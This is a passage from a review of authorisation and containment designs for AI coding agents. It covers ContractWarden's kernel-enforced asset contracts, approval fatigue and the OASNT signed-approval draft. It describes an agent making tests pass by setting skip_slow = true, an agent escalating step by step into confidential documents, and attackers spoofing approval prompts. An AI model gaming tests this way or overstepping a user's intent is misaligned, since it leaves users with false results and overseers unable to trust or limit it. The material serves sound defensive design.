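Some cases are hard to decide even with a complete history. An agent might legitimately read customer records to fix a bug, then need to download a library. A strict rule would block the download, while a looser one would require checking whether the request contains customer data, which the model may have summarised or reworded. Errico lists tracking data through a model as an open research problem.

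### A person's decision for a whole task

In ContractWarden, the person who sets the limits for a task keeps a list of *assets*, meaning files and directories that matter. For each task τ, a *contract* gives every asset in the list R one of three settings:

Γ_τ : R → {allow, deny, no_egress}

In the running example, the contract might allow access to the project's source code, deny access to the SSH directory and mark a file of database passwords "no egress". The agent could read the passwords to run a test, but any process that read them would lose network access.

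Cui and colleagues separate the proposal of a contract from its approval and installation:

1. A language model may propose a setting for each asset. It needs only identifiers and descriptions, not the files' real paths.
2. The person confirms or changes every setting. The software rejects a contract that omits an asset, repeats one or includes an unknown one.
3. A launcher creates the agent's process but holds it before any untrusted code runs. It gives a privileged service the contract and a handle to that exact process, which is safer than a reusable process number.
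4. The service converts the paths to inodes, installs the rules in the kernel and reads them back to confirm them. Only then does the launcher release the process. If any step fails, the process stays blocked.

From then on, the kernel enforces the contract. The network restriction spreads through processes and files, much as ActPlane's labels do. Each process and file carries a pair ⟨L, E⟩, where L records the tasks that have influenced it and E records whether it has lost network access. When one process or file influences another, the kernel combines their pairs:

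⟨L₁, E₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨L₂, E₂⟩ = ⟨L₁ ∨ L₂, E₁ ∨ E₂⟩

The result keeps every restriction from both sides, so passing data through an intermediate file or program doesn't remove one.

Cui and colleagues tested 19 properties of ContractWarden 30 times each, in random order. They judged each run by what the system calls returned and what happened to the files and connections, not by ContractWarden's logs. In one test, a process opened a network connection and then read a restricted file. It could send data before the read but not afterwards. In another, the researchers introduced six setup errors and confirmed that the agent's process never started.

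The 570 successful runs repeat only 19 scenarios, which the researchers designed around ContractWarden's own threat model. One scenario counts as a pass even though it shows that a rule on a directory covers new files only up to 31 levels down. The researchers also ran ActPlane once on each property, and it fully passed nine, though many of the differences arise because ActPlane was built for another purpose.

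In a separate test, opening, reading and closing a file a million times took 765 ms without ContractWarden and 1,020 ms with it, about a quarter of a microsecond more per cycle. The slowdown is 33% because the benchmark does almost nothing else. Loading ContractWarden without registering the test process already added 14%, so other programs on the machine may slow down too. The researchers did not test realistic agent workloads.

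ContractWarden protects only the assets on the list, so its protection depends on how well a person chooses them. Cui and colleagues excluded the time a person takes to decide, and they ran no user study, so their work doesn't show how often people would choose well. The system also treats a process that has permission to write to a file as if it had written to it, which can restrict processes that never passed on sensitive data. It has no list of permitted network destinations, so an agent that uses a cloud model would lose contact with that model after reading a "no egress" file. The prototype has no trusted way to restore access.

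The contract has no signature, but an issuer could sign it and include it in the token that launches the agent. One human decision would then cover every action within the contract's limits.

### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents instead ask for approval of individual actions. NVIDIA writes that developers who must approve actions repeatedly may begin to approve risky ones without review, which it calls *habituation*. Errico writes that agents make hundreds of tool calls a minute. Even at 100 a minute, a person would have 0.6 seconds to review each one.

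Asking less often creates the opposite risk. NVIDIA wants approval each time an action breaks the isolation rules, and considers it inadequate to let one approval cover many runs. This is compatible with asking less often only if such actions are rare. Fixed rules can handle routine writes, and a person can review the staged result of a task together instead of reviewing forty separate edits. Errico also suggests grouping similar requests and varying the threshold with the risk, but treats both as directions for research.

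Even a person who reads approval prompts carefully depends on them to describe the action accurately. Errico cites work in which attackers manipulated these prompts to show a different action from the one that ran.

### Signing what the person saw

Thallapelly (2026), in *OASNT*, proposes a token that covers both the action and its description. A person's phone, for example, would handle an approval as follows:

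1. The phone receives the proposed action and builds the text of the request directly from it.
2. The person reads the text and approves.
3. A key in the phone's secure hardware signs a hash of the action and a hash of the displayed text, along with a nonce and an expiry time.
4. The system that will carry out the action recomputes both hashes from its own description of it. It refuses if either differs or if the hash of the text is missing.

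For the change to `settings.toml`, the phone could display this text, where `C` again stands for the hash of the new file:

```
file.replace
change: debug = true
content_sha256: C
target: /home/ana/project/settings.toml
```

The second hash stops a program from showing the person one action and getting a signature for another. It also lets an investigator confirm later which text the phone signed.

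The format suits payments better than code. A reader can understand a payment's recipient and amount but not a content hash, so the designer has to add a readable `change` field that the verifier can compute for itself. The draft also replaces each line break inside a value with the two characters `\n`, so a forty-line change would appear as one long run of text, which few people would read closely.

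The phone's key must use the ES256 signature algorithm, because the secure hardware in iPhones does not support Ed25519. An issuer could verify the phone's signature and then sign its own action token, so the enforcement point needs only one algorithm. Thallapelly recommends that approvals expire within 120 seconds and requires the verifier to set its own maximum. OASNT supplies only authorisation and does not intercept system calls.

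The signature makes the displayed text verifiable but doesn't reduce approval fatigue. Someone who taps "approve" without reading still produces a valid token. Thallapelly says the signature must not count as proof of comprehension or of legal consent. The phone also reports on its own integrity, and a fully compromised phone could falsely report that it is clean.

OASNT is one person's Internet-Draft and is not a standard. The current version expires on 16 February 2027. It includes worked examples for checking an implementation but no trials with users.

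### The intent gap

A valid signature proves that a key authorised certain bytes, but not that a person meant the result. Suppose Ana wants working code and asks her agent to get the tests passing. The agent proposes adding `skip_slow = true` to `settings.toml`, her phone displays exactly that line, and she approves it. The phone's signature is valid and the issuer's token matches the write, but the tests pass because the failing one no longer runs.

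This can happen without an attacker. Errico describes a user asking an agent to prepare for a client meeting. The agent looks up the client, searches the client's emails, notices a mention of a competitor's prices, researches the competitor and finally opens confidential strategy documents. Each step has a plausible reason, so someone approving them one at a time might never object. A history rule could stop the last step, but only if somebody had marked the documents as sensitive. Errico leaves open whether software can ever infer intent reliably, or whether some attacks will always look the same as legitimate work.

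Ana would learn much more from the prompt "One test will no longer run" than from `skip_slow = true`. But OASNT excludes such explanations, because the verifier must be able to rebuild the displayed text from the action alone. The explanation would have to come from software that can analyze the test suite, and if that software were the agent, Ana would be relying on the program that the approval is meant to control. The issuer could instead run the tests on the staged copy and report how many ran before and after the change. This works for results that someone thought to measure in advance.

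People will notice other mistakes only after the agent has acted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore requires that a person be able to limit each consequential action beforehand, trace it to whoever authorised it and contest it afterwards. The review found few documented systems that reliably meet all three conditions. To contest the change, Ana would have to find the approval that let the agent skip the test, restore the old `settings.toml` and withdraw any later approvals that relied on the passing result.
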